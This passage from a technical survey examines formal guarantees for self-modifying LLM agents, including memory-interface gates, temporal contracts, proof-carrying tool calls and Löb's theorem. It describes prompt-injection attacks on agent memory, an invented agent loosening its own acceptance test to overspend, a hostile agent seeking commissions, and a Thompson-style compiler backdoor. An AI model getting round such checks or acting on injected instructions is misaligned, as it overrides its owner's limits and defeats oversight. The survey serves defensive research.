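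In their counterexample, without the requirement, the triple {true} *X* := *X* mod 2 {*X* is 0 or 1} could be accepted, since the command replaces *X* with its remainder after division by 2. Suppose *X* and *Y* are both 0 with probability one half and otherwise both 1. The precondition "true" mentions no variables, so it is independent of *Y*. With "*Y* is 0 or 1" as the frame, the rule would then prove that *X* and *Y* are independent after the command, although they are always equal. Jereb and Simpson reject the triple because the command faults when *X* has no value, which "true" does not rule out.

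For the purchasing agent, this result supports the last row of the table above. A cell that certainly contains 500 is independent of everything else, so if C cannot write to `limit`, the frame rule applies no matter how randomly C writes its notes. The result does not support the first row, because successive summaries of the same notes depend on one another.

Two notes may not be independent even if C rewrites them separately. In Jereb and Simpson's logic, independent parts of memory may share a variable only if its value is certain. By analogy, two rewrites can share a fixed model and prompt and still be independent. But if the supplier sometimes switches to a weaker model without notice, both rewrites may fail together.

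Jereb and Simpson treat a simple language without parallel threads and have not yet built a full proof system. Other logics combine randomness with concurrency. *Probabilistic Concurrent Reasoning in Outcome Logic* (2024) lets threads share memory under an invariant, and warns that random shared state can introduce correlations "in very subtle ways". Foxtrot, presented in *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2025), is a separation logic for proving that one higher-order concurrent probabilistic program can safely replace another inside any larger program, with all results checked in Rocq. Both logics are for programs whose text specifies the distribution of each random choice, but no such text specifies the probability that a model's summary will keep a rule, so that probability has to come from tests.

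### Probabilistic contracts for a whole agent

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a way to combine such numbers. Each layer has a contract to provide its guarantee with a stated probability if its assumption holds, and each layer's guarantee implies the next layer's assumption. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms and bring water to residents who need it.

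- **The user layer** checks the plan against the user's intent, permissions and policies before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water.
- **The operational layer** checks whether the current situation is one in which the robot is certified to act. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- **The functional layer** monitors and corrects the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

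Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are necessary, because the information for each check arrives at a different time. The argument is more convincing for a robot than for a purchasing agent, which has no physical movement to monitor.

Their illustrative probabilities for the three guarantees are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. If nothing is known about how failures overlap, the chance that all three hold is at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77. The chain rule gives an exact value if the later probabilities are conditional on the earlier layers succeeding. With conditional values of 0.94 and 0.96, the result is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857. The same two calculations gave 0 and 0.37 for the 100 rewrites.

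Another formula starts with 0.77 and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. Bensalem and colleagues present the result as a lower bound, but it can exceed the true value because the formula doesn't subtract the probability that all three layers fail. In their example it gives 0.830, while the full calculation from the same failure rates gives 0.826.

A strong layer cannot make up for a weak one. If the operational layer's probability fell to 0.75, the simple bound would drop from 0.77 to 0.62, and raising the other two layers' probabilities to 0.99 would raise the bound only to 0.73.

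Bensalem and colleagues call their bounds a "certification target rather than deployable certificates", partly because nobody yet knows how to estimate the probabilities well. Standard statistical methods assume independent trials, but each step of an agent depends on the steps before it. Errors in the estimates accumulate from layer to layer. If several layers use the same model, one fault can make them all fail. Someone also has to measure every probability again if the supplier replaces the model.

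A guarantee can also lapse because its assumptions change. Like a rely-guarantee specification, an ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to the violation, but no adequate measure exists of how much two plans or instructions differ in meaning, which such contracts require. An agent that rewrites its memory changes the conditions of the original test with every consolidation. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a success rate measured when the lessons were at their best would have overstated the agent's performance a few hundred updates later.

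The proposal also covers only one agent. Messages from other agents can lead an agent to false beliefs even when no single message is malicious, and the user layer does not certify them. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person. The purchasing agent would need a similar layer even if it worked alone, because each note that C writes for D works like a message from another agent, and none of the three contracts traces the note back to the owner.

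## Enforcing guarantees at the memory interface

Ordinary software can record where each note came from and refuse a write. This makes it possible to leave the language model unverified and instead prove properties of the software that every read, write and action must pass through. The xv6 proof treats sandboxed programs the same way.

In rely-guarantee terms, the interface enforces the guarantee condition that nobody can prove the model satisfies. Let S be the set of steps the model might propose, possibly all steps, and let G be the set of steps the guarantee permits. The interface applies a proposed step if it is in G and otherwise leaves memory unchanged. The possible memory steps are then (S ∩ G) ∪ I, where I is the set of steps that change nothing. If G includes I, as Jones requires, all of these steps are in G, whatever S contains.

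For the purchasing agent, G is the guarantee that the consolidation, C, never raises `limit`. The missing half of the rely-guarantee proof then only has to cover the few lines of code that discard any increase as part of the write.

### A check with a fallback

*SEVerA* puts a check of this kind around individual model calls. A planning model writes an agent as a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For each model call, the planning model must supply a contract and a fallback. The fallback is a short program that uses no model and that Dafny has verified against the contract. When the agent runs, the software requests up to K answers from the model and returns the first that passes the check. If none passes, it runs the fallback.

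The result meets the contract in both cases, so the guarantee survives retraining. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, g_θ for the guarded call, Φ for its precondition and Ψ for its postcondition. The theorem is that for every θ and every input *x*,

Φ(*x*) ⇒ Ψ(*x*, g_θ(*x*)).

Retraining can change how often the fallback runs, but it cannot make the call break its contract. One guarded call in the paper must return a number between two bounds, and its fallback replaces any number outside them with the nearest bound. For the purchasing agent, a guarded call could ask C for a new value for `limit`, reject anything above the old value, and return the old value instead.

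The constraints did not make the agents less capable in the paper's tests. On a task that requires annotating a program so that Dafny can verify it, *SEVerA* succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. It violated no formal constraints on any of the four kinds of task.

However, *SEVerA* assumes the library functions an agent calls are pure, meaning their results depend only on their inputs. A function that reads a cell another activity may change is not pure, so its theorem doesn't cover interference. The contract also has to be something software can check, such as "the new figure is no higher than the old one." This rules out contracts like "the summary keeps every condition the owner attached."

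### Hiding untrusted text behind handles

*PerMIT* controls each note by its source, without judging what the note means. The software trusts text the user typed and values the user has confirmed. Web pages, files, emails, pasted text and all other tool outputs are untrusted.

The system uses two models. A protected agent plans and calls tools but cannot read untrusted text. A separate reader can search and summarise that text but cannot call tools. When the agent needs something from untrusted memory, it receives an opaque handle, a label that it can pass to a tool without seeing the content. The agent uses memory through seven operations:

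| Operation | Effect | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| write | Stores a note the agent composed | An acknowledgement |
| recall | Looks up a stored item | The text if it is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| fill | Has the reader search untrusted memory | A handle |
| crystallize | Has the reader write a summary, which stays untrusted | A handle |
| display | Shows content to the user | An acknowledgement |
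| confirm | Asks for approval of exact content for a named tool | The decision and, if approved, access to the text |
| evict | Deletes an item | An acknowledgement |

Even a handle could leak information if its number depended on what the reader found, so the software numbers handles in the order of the agent's operations and returns the same handle whether a search succeeds, fails or finds nothing.

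Stored items never change. Approval creates a new trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted, so summarising a note cannot make it trusted. This addresses a problem measured in other memory systems, where consolidation kept a claim but dropped the restrictions on its use.

Sensitive tools, such as one that sends email, sit behind a confirmation gate. An argument passes without a new confirmation only if it exactly matches something the user typed or has already confirmed for that tool. A handle always triggers the gate, which shows the exact hidden content, its source and the user's instruction. A person, a model or both can decide whether to confirm.

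### The two integrity theorems

The first theorem, Action Integrity, covers every call to a sensitive tool *t* with arguments *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ. For each argument *v*ᵢ,

typed(*v*ᵢ) or confirmed(*v*ᵢ, *t*).

The second theorem concerns noninterference, which means that one party's activity does not affect what another party observes. Strict noninterference would make untrusted memory useless, since nothing in it could affect the agent. *PerMIT* therefore allows endorsement, a deliberate step that marks an untrusted value as trusted.

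Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that start with the same trusted memory and have the same typed inputs, random choices and schedule. Their untrusted memory may be completely different. Let DT be the full record of what the software displayed and what the user decided, and let Beh be the agent's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

Hostile text can therefore affect the agent only by changing something on the display or a decision about it.

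The proof covers any strategy because it treats the model as an arbitrary function from its history and random choices to its next operation. Both runs start with the same history, so the function returns the same operation in each. If the operation displays nothing, the reply is a fixed message, a handle that depends only on the operation, or trusted text that is the same in both runs. If it displays something, the equal records ensure that the decisions and any released text match. The histories are therefore still equal after the step and, by induction, throughout the run. The proof still holds if the model is replaced, since it assumes no particular function. The model can also be nondeterministic, because the argument works for each sequence of random choices.

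Both theorems assume that the software labels sources correctly, never alters stored items and displays content faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever approves a value intends that exact value for that tool. The Lean proof assistant has checked both theorems for a single user and runs of any length. The proofs about sharing memory between users, and part of the treatment of batched calls, are on paper only.

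"Trusted" here means authorised, not necessarily true. Both theorems still hold if a user types the wrong limit or approves a false note. The agent learns from an approval only that the user accepted the text.

The deployed software also has to match the formal model. *PerMIT* reports such a mismatch in a different defence, which should have blocked outgoing messages after an agent read untrusted text. Two of twenty attacks succeeded in each of two configurations because the email-search tool recorded the untrusted read in one component, while the sending tool checked another.

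### What the attack tests measured

Trojan Hippo tests whether hostile text that enters an agent's memory in one session can make the agent leak private data in a later one. When the agent searched an undefended memory, attacks succeeded 80% of the time against Kimi-K2.5, 20% against GPT-5.4 and never against Claude Sonnet 4.6. With *PerMIT*, when a model made the gate's decisions, no attack succeeded in any of 21 combinations of agent and gate model.

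These zeros are weaker evidence for the gate than they appear, because a control version that approved every request still held attack success to between 0 and 10% on the four agents tested. The reader may have returned harmless text or refused the attack, so the gate did not always have anything harmful to judge. *PerMIT* also leaves open how well the gate models would resist text that attackers had adapted to fool them.

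Once enough users endorse an item, it becomes "community-confirmed", and later users can use it without confirming it again. In a test on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, communities of up to 90 agents built shared notes this way, with ten endorsements required. None of 12 hostile entries became community-confirmed. With notes from 90 agents, a new agent's average score on telecom tasks rose from 0.65 to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.79 to 0.89 for Kimi-K2.5. GLM-5, which already scored 0.96, barely improved. The notes produced no detectable gain on banking tasks, where agents could already look up most of what they needed.

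All the reviewers in each community came from the same model family, so they may have tended to miss the same problems. In *PerMIT*'s simulations, harmful entries were more likely to gain enough approvals when reviewers' mistakes were correlated.

### Contracts over sequences of tool calls

Action Integrity applies to each argument separately, but an owner may also want rules about the order or number of actions, which rely and guarantee conditions alone cannot express. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) expresses such rules as formulas about the whole sequence of tool calls. In its system, ContrAgent, each contract has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent's actions.

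The formulas use temporal operators such as G ("always") and U ("until"). G(Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2) limits a session to two transfers. In one example from the paper, the agent must obtain approval before making a refund, and no refund may exceed $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call before the tool runs and reports to the agent which rule the call would have broken.

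ContrAgent compiles each formula into a finite automaton, a machine that updates its state after every call. This works well for safety properties because a violation is definite as soon as it occurs. A rule that every refund must eventually have a confirmation message cannot be violated while the session continues, so ContrAgent checks it when the session ends. It also looks for contracts that cannot all be satisfied together. Xiao and colleagues leave composing contracts across several agents to future work.

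They tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker agent, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell to 45% when the rules were in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. The weaker agent completed only 68% of permitted tasks under ContrAgent, because blocking bad calls does not provide the agent with good ones.

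The contracts enforce only rules that someone has written down. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs and found that the contracts caught about 75%. They attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts. ContrAgent's check for hostile instructions is also less reliable for agents that rewrite their memory, because it looks for values copied from tool outputs and loses track of information that a model has reworded. *PerMIT* keeps the untrusted label on a reader's summary however much the wording changes.

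### A proof for each call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) allows any rule that the parties can state precisely. It leaves the hard reasoning to the agent, which must send a machine-checkable proof with every tool call. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

The contract includes a constraint C on the system's state (not to be confused with the consolidation) and a function View that gives the part of the state the agent can see. Each tool T has a model D_T of every state the system may pass through while the tool runs. To make a call with input *i* after seeing *v*, the agent must prove that every active state *s* with View(*s*) = *v* and C(*s*) meets two conditions:

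- D_T permits the call from *s*.
- Every state *s*′ with D_T(*i*, *s*, *s*′) satisfies C(*s*′).

The agent must therefore know, from what it can see, that the call is safe, and the constraint must hold both during and after the call. The state may change while the agent is writing its proof, so a request covers up to *n* steps of the Airlock's own control routine, and the proof must work for every state those steps could produce. The request expires after *n* steps.

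In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent with a budget of 2,000 euros and a rule that every hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the required statement is false and no correct proof exists. The Airlock therefore blocks the booking without having to detect the conflict of interest.

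The main theorem is that the protection the parties specified holds from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is hostile. It has seven assumptions:

- The proof checker is sound.
- The tool models cover everything that can happen during a call, including changes made by outsiders.
- The control routine starts and keeps the contract within its constraint.
- The Airlock runs as specified.
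- The recorded state describes the world correctly.
- The constraint on the records implies the protection specified for the world.
- The agent has no other way to act on the system.

The first four are enough to show that the constraint holds for the recorded state. None of the seven requires the agent to be honest or competent.

Developers can package tools, models and proofs as reusable modules. Two modules with separate state can run together if each causes only changes that the other allows for while it waits. Ciliberto and colleagues say that rely-guarantee reasoning addresses whether modules meet this condition. For example, a merchant may charge for an earlier purchase while the agent is booking a hotel, so the payment module must allow for charges while it is idle. A budget that covers two payment modules still needs its own proof.

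The payment module records each instruction before sending it and keeps the record even if the request times out. An agent that loses its own note of a payment would still have an accurate record of what it might have spent.

Lean has checked the framework's proofs, but Ciliberto and colleagues report no tests of whether agents can find the required proofs in time or with reasonable resources. They note that any such test should count completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that rejects everything would commit no violations but complete no tasks.

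### The purchasing agent behind an interface

A hypothetical design for the purchasing agent combines these ideas. The owner's limit is in a structured record *r* that only the owner can change. The memory server labels every note with its source and enforces the gate. The payment tool compares the price with the limit in *r* in the same step as the payment, and checks a running total against a separate budget of 500.

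| Event | Does the interface prevent the bad payment? |
|---|---|
| C shortens "500, or 1,000 with approval" to "1,000", and the deliberation, D, tries to pay 900 | Yes, because *r* is still 500 |
| The owner lowers the limit to 200 while D plans to pay 450 | Yes, because the tool checks the current limit |
| Two deliberations each try to pay 300 | Yes, because the second would exceed the total |
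| A web page tells the agent to pay a fraudster 400 | Only if someone rejects the request at the gate |
| New notes push the rule about new suppliers out of D's context | No, unless the payment tool enforces that rule |
| The owner approves a false invoice for 400 | No |
| D spends 400 on goods nobody needs | No |

The gate alone would not enforce the limit. The owner typed "500, or 1,000 with approval". If the software stores each typed figure as a separate value, as it does with an email address in one of *PerMIT*'s examples, a payment of exactly 1,000 would match a typed value and need no confirmation. Action Integrity would hold even though the agent had spent more than 500 without approval. *PerMIT* acknowledges that an approved value isn't tied to a particular argument, task, purpose or time. A figure approved as an invoice number could later be used as a payment amount.

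A proof-carrying contract could tie the amount to the limit, but it would need careful wording. Under the clause "total spending is at most the current limit", the owner could cause a breach by lowering the limit to 200 after the agent had spent 450. The clause should compare each payment with the limit in force at the time. Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar warning about a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match.

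### The cost in confirmations and usefulness

Under *PerMIT*, the purchasing agent would need confirmation for most new prices, since the owner has not typed them. In tests on harmless tasks, the gate received 98 to 125 requests per 120 checks. When the agent's own model decided which requests to approve, it wrongly rejected 9 to 14% of them for the four main agents. Two small models wrongly rejected 8 to 32%.

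These mistakes made the agents less useful. Kimi-K2.5 averaged 91% across seven capabilities when every decision at the gate was correct, but 71% when one of the small models decided. GPT-5.4 averaged 89% with correct decisions, 83% when it judged its own requests, and 99% when it searched an undefended memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with *PerMIT* and correct decisions (97%) than with the undefended memory (86%), though the two systems also retrieve text differently.

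*PerMIT* reduces the burden of confirmations by reusing approvals. A user who keeps an approved copy never has to approve the same value for the same tool twice, and in a simulated community of 120 users, sharing cut the required approvals by 38%. But with reuse, an old approval could authorise a new and unsuitable payment. On the telecom tasks, agents given only community-confirmed notes also scored lower on average than agents given all the shared notes, for all three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.80 with only the confirmed notes and 0.88 with all of them.

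*PerMIT* did not measure how long people take to review requests. An owner who gets a request with nearly every order may start approving requests without reading them, and Action Integrity's assumption that approval reflects intention would then be false.

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that asking a person to approve every action defeats much of the purpose of delegation. Their framework replaces those approvals with the work of writing a contract and finding proofs. To help with this work, they suggest reusable templates and assistants that look for outcomes the contract permits but the parties would not want, though they have not tested either. If an assistant finds that the contract allows a trip with mismatched dates, for instance, the family can correct the contract before signing.

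All of these designs also require that the agent cannot edit the code that checks it.

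## Whether an agent can verify changes to its own reasoning and checks

Some agents keep their acceptance test, or even their proof rules, in the same store as their notes. An engineer might still hope to prove such an agent safe by induction over its versions. If the first version is safe, and every change the agent accepts preserves safety, then every later version is safe. This is Lamport's induction applied to whole versions of the agent instead of memory states.

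The second premise is about the test that decides which changes to accept. If a change can replace that test, the premise has to hold for every test the agent will ever use. In another invented example, the purchasing agent keeps its test in a cell called `check`, and `auth` stays at 500. The original test accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that every payment until the next change will be within `auth`.

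| Version | Test in `check` | Payment rule | Payments within `auth`? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every change needs a proof | At most 500 | yes |
| 1 | Every change needs a proof, except those labelled "wording" | At most 500 | yes |
| 2 | Same as version 1 | At most 1,000 | no |

The first change doesn't affect payments, so it comes with a correct proof. The second is labeled "wording", and the new test accepts it. Version 2 overspends, even though the original test never accepted a version that did.

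Repairing the argument requires a stronger invariant. A version is good if its payments, and those of every version its test could lead to, are within `auth`. Version 1 is not good, so the original test should have rejected it. But checking whether a version is good requires establishing facts about that version's test and everything the test might accept. If the test never changes, engineers can prove it sound once, before the agent starts. Otherwise the agent has to produce a new proof whenever it changes its test.

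### A compiler that compiles itself

The induction does work for some programs that produce their own successors. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Adam Chlipala gives the example of a compiler proven to always produce output that behaves like the source program. If the compiler is written in the language it compiles, it can compile its own source code, and the proof covers that translation too. By induction, the compiler is still correct after any number of rounds. The verified compiler CakeML can compile itself, but CompCert cannot because it compiles C and is written in Rocq's language.

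The theorem and the definitions of the two languages stay the same. The compiler also never has to check its successor, because the original proof covers every program it might compile.

Chlipala also recounts an attack that Ken Thompson described in 1984. An attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a backdoor to one particular program, and adds the same alteration whenever it compiles itself. The attacker then restores the compiler's original source code. The backdoor survives in the machine code but appears in no source file. An agent that could edit the compiler used to build `check` could subvert the test in the same way without changing its source code.

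A correct theorem can also omit something important. For example, a compiler that serves many users could translate every program correctly but choose between equivalent translations in a way that reveals one user's code to another. Chlipala suggests writing a list of safe behaviours and letting the system make a single choice from it.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem implies that `check` cannot correctly decide, for every version that might be proposed, whether it is safe. The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

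No algorithm can determine for every agent whether it will overspend. Given any program H, we can write an agent that first runs H and then, if H finishes, pays 1,000,000. This agent overspends exactly when H finishes. A perfect test for overspending could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the xv6 kernel or the payment function in `buy`. It also allows a test that sometimes rejects safe programs. For example, `check` could accept a change only if it comes with a valid proof of safety that is at most a million steps long. If the proof rules are sound, this test always finishes and never accepts an unsafe change.

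*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, which it represents as a computable function from each program to its successor. It proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a certified safety property will survive the next modification, and concludes that certification can persist only for systems that have "stopped evolving semantically".

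That conclusion goes further than the theorem. An agent can keep changing indefinitely without losing its guarantee if a gate rejects every change that lacks a proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts such measures as sacrifices, and the agent does lose some improvements that are safe but unproven. That loss seems small for an agent that only has to respect a spending limit.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so need its own supervisor. This argument doesn't apply if the agent has to supply the proof. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a small program can check it. As Chlipala explains in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, the checker only has to confirm that each step uses a permitted rule correctly.

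### Löb's theorem

An agent faces a different obstacle when it wants to approve a successor that will rely on proofs of its own. Let T be the agent's formal system, including its axioms and proof rules, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can prove that any proof it has of a statement would be correct only when it can already prove that statement.

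The proof uses three conditions, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- **Necessitation:** if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **Axiom K:** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **Axiom 4:** T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. ψ means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Any system with enough arithmetic contains such a sentence. Now suppose T proves □φ → φ.

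1. By the choice of ψ, T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ).
2. Necessitation and two uses of axiom K give □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. Axiom 4 gives □ψ → □□ψ, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Combining this with the assumption □φ → φ gives □ψ → φ.
5. That formula is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ and, by necessitation, □ψ.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give φ.

Suppose the agent acts only when T proves an action safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It knows that the successor will take an action *a* only if T proves *a* safe, written □safe(*a*). To conclude that every such action is safe, T has to prove □safe(*a*) → safe(*a*) for every *a*. By Löb's theorem, T then proves safe(*a*) for every *a*, even an unsafe action such as paying a fraudster. If T is sound, the agent therefore cannot approve the successor this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents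 for Self-Modifying AI* (2013).

The obstacle disappears if the agent can predict each of its successor's actions and prove it safe directly, but then it gains little from having a cleverer successor. The Alignment Forum's page *Vingean reflection* compares reasoning about a cleverer successor to reasoning about the chess computer Deep Blue. People could not predict its moves, but they could conclude from the way it searched that its moves were aimed at winning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

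The obstacle posed by Löb's theorem also applies to reasoners with limited computing power. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for them. The obstacle also affects logics of knowledge, in which anything an agent A knows is true (K_A φ → φ for every φ). *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that the standard logics become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and offers two alternatives that avoid this.

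### Proposed ways round the Löbian obstacle

An agent can approve a successor that uses a formal system T if the agent itself uses a stronger system, T plus the axiom "everything T proves is true." But that successor needs a still weaker system for its own successor, so if the first agent starts with a fixed number of these axioms, its line of successors eventually runs out of them.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff look for agents that approve highly similar successors, which they call tiling agents because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of discussions at a MIRI workshop, describes the strengths and faults of two of their constructions:

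- **Marcello's waterfall** permits an endless chain of trusted successors, but the agent has to modify itself at every step. It also suffers from the procrastination paradox. The agent trusts its successor to achieve the goal, so it postpones the work, and every successor may do the same. A later version, the consistency waterfall, avoids the paradox.
- **Model polymorphism** avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the paradox, but the agent trusts an exact copy of itself for only some of its goals. It can trust the copy's future decisions but not the copy's answer to the decision it faces now.

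The workshop summary also describes a memory problem. An agent proves a difficult statement φ and writes it in a notebook because its internal storage is nearly full. A week later it reads the note and infers that it must have proved φ, which gives it □φ. To conclude φ, it needs □φ → φ, which it generally cannot prove. An agent with a memory store could avoid the problem by saving the proof with the statement and rechecking it to obtain φ directly, but this takes more storage and time.

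Nik Weaver's proposal for the notebook lets the agent act on □φ, □□φ and so on as if each were φ, without adding □φ → φ to its beliefs. This works for the notebook but not for the original obstacle. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Weaver also considers letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

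Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong observed. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version. They show that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself, assuming that only outward behaviour affects the agent's utility. Their first theorem for a more realistic agent, which chooses one action at a time, also assumes no coordination failures between its decisions, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

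These results concern an agent's preferences, so they do not show that its actions are safe. An agent with a mistaken utility function could be just as willing to keep it. Demski and colleagues also treat memory as part of what the agent observes, so if an agent rewrites a standing instruction in its notes, their formalism represents this as a new observation rather than a self-modification.

### A claim that no invariant is secure inside rewritable source

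Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that a program cannot guarantee a safety rule stored in its own source code. Their programs contain a full description of themselves, an evaluator V and a modifier M. At each step, a program simulates itself for up to T steps, evaluates the result with V and uses M to write its successor. If *f*_T is the simulation, the successor of program *e* is

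*e*′ = M(V(*f*_T(*e*))).

By their completeness theorem, some finite sequence of modifications can turn any such program into any other source code. They infer that, for any safety rule in the source code, some sequence removes it, and that the evaluator can't prevent this because it is part of the same code. Only a boundary outside the program, such as separate software, hardware or an institution, could protect the rule unconditionally.

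The proof replaces the program's evaluator with one that accepts everything, and its modifier with one that steps through all possible texts. But by the paper's definition, each step uses the evaluator and modifier already in the program. If that modifier always returns the source unchanged, the program's only successor is itself, so the theorem is false as stated. It would hold if someone could install any evaluator and modifier at any time, without using the old ones to make the change.

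A rule stored in rewritable source survives by induction if every write must pass the current evaluator, and the evaluator accepts only changes that preserve both the rule and an equally strict evaluator. Storage alone doesn't protect the rule. Such an evaluator is difficult to build, and Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about successors that reason in the same way.

The assumption of free replacement is realistic for many language-model agents, though. If the consolidation, C, can write to any file, it can overwrite `check` without running it. In that case, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's advice to put the safeguard outside the agent's reach is sound, although their theorem does not establish it.

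### Systems that change their own software

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite almost all of itself. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe it, the machine starts with a problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, environment, rewards and initial state. The proof searcher looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now gives higher expected utility than continuing to search. If it finds a valid proof before the deadline, the machine switches. The new program can replace the proof searcher and the text of the axioms, but not the hardware's rules, the clock or the inputs.

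By Schmidhuber's theorem, every such switch is optimal if the machine can express its utility function formally and its axioms are consistent. But consistent axioms can still misdescribe the hardware or the owner's wishes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a switch is optimal in the real world. The machine maximises utility, so it respects a spending limit only if doing so serves its utility function. Löb's theorem may prevent the machine from proving the value of a successor that will rely on future proofs from the same axioms, though it doesn't prevent proofs about particular rewrites.

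Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, is a working program that can replace its own proof checker. It starts with a small kernel that accepts only basic proof steps. A user can install a more powerful checker after proving in Milawa that every statement the new checker accepts has a proof under the original rules. The new checker accepts larger steps, which makes proofs shorter, but it doesn't make any additional statements provable.

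This requirement avoids the Löbian obstacle because it concerns only how the new checker compares with the old rules, so Milawa doesn't have to prove that those rules are sound. Davis and Myreen proved that outside Milawa, using HOL4, along with the fact that the kernel, about 2,000 lines of Lisp, follows the logic. They then combined these proofs with a verified Lisp system in x86 machine code to prove that Milawa prints only true theorems when it runs on that system. The result still depends on the correctness of HOL4 and of the processor model.

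*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies a similar idea to interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. In a tower of interpreters, a program can change the rules of the interpreter one level above it. A gate accepts each change only with a Lean proof that it is a conservative extension, which adds behaviour without altering existing results. In one example, a change makes the previously meaningless expression (2 3 4) mean 2 × 3 × 4, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate blocks a change that would double every numerical result. The gate's own policy can also change, but only through the gate one level up. Lean's proof kernel stays fixed at every level.

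The self-modifying agents in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) use language models to prove mathematical theorems. They can rewrite their prompts, tools and proof workflow, as well as the procedure that proposes further changes. A fixed runtime controls Lean, the scoring and the choice of tasks. A new version only has to pass basic tests of whether it runs, and doesn't need a proof that the change is an improvement.

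Li and colleagues took several precautions to prevent agents from interfering with the checker. The runtime ignores an agent's report of success and rechecks each proof against the original statement. It rejects commands that could substitute an easier theorem, as well as the placeholders that let Lean accept an unfinished proof. The agents' code runs in separate processes on a copy of the workspace, and the runtime reverts or rejects any tampering with protected files.

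After 15 generations of tasks that became harder as the agents improved, the best agent tested solved 45.1% of 244 held-out problems, up from 12.7% for the first agent. The best agent from a run with fixed tasks solved 32.0%. Performance did not rise with every generation, but every proof counted in these scores had passed Lean.

| System | What can change | What stays fixed | What the guarantee covers |
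|---|---|---|---|
| Self-compiling verified compiler | The compiler's machine code | The theorem and both language definitions | Every version translates correctly |
| Gödel machine | Almost all the software, including the proof searcher | The hardware's rules, the clock and the inputs | Each switch is optimal, if the axioms are true |
| Milawa | The proof checker | The logic and the kernel's rule for installing checkers | Every printed theorem is true |
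| Amin's tower | Interpreter rules and gate policies | Lean's kernel and the results of the base interpreter | Existing results stay the same |
| Li and colleagues' agents | Prompts, tools and workflow | The runtime, including Lean and the scoring | Every proof that counts is correct |

Li and colleagues' design is the closest to a deployed agent. Like a fixed payment tool, it gives a guarantee about the agent's outputs rather than its reasoning.

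### Accepting changes on test evidence

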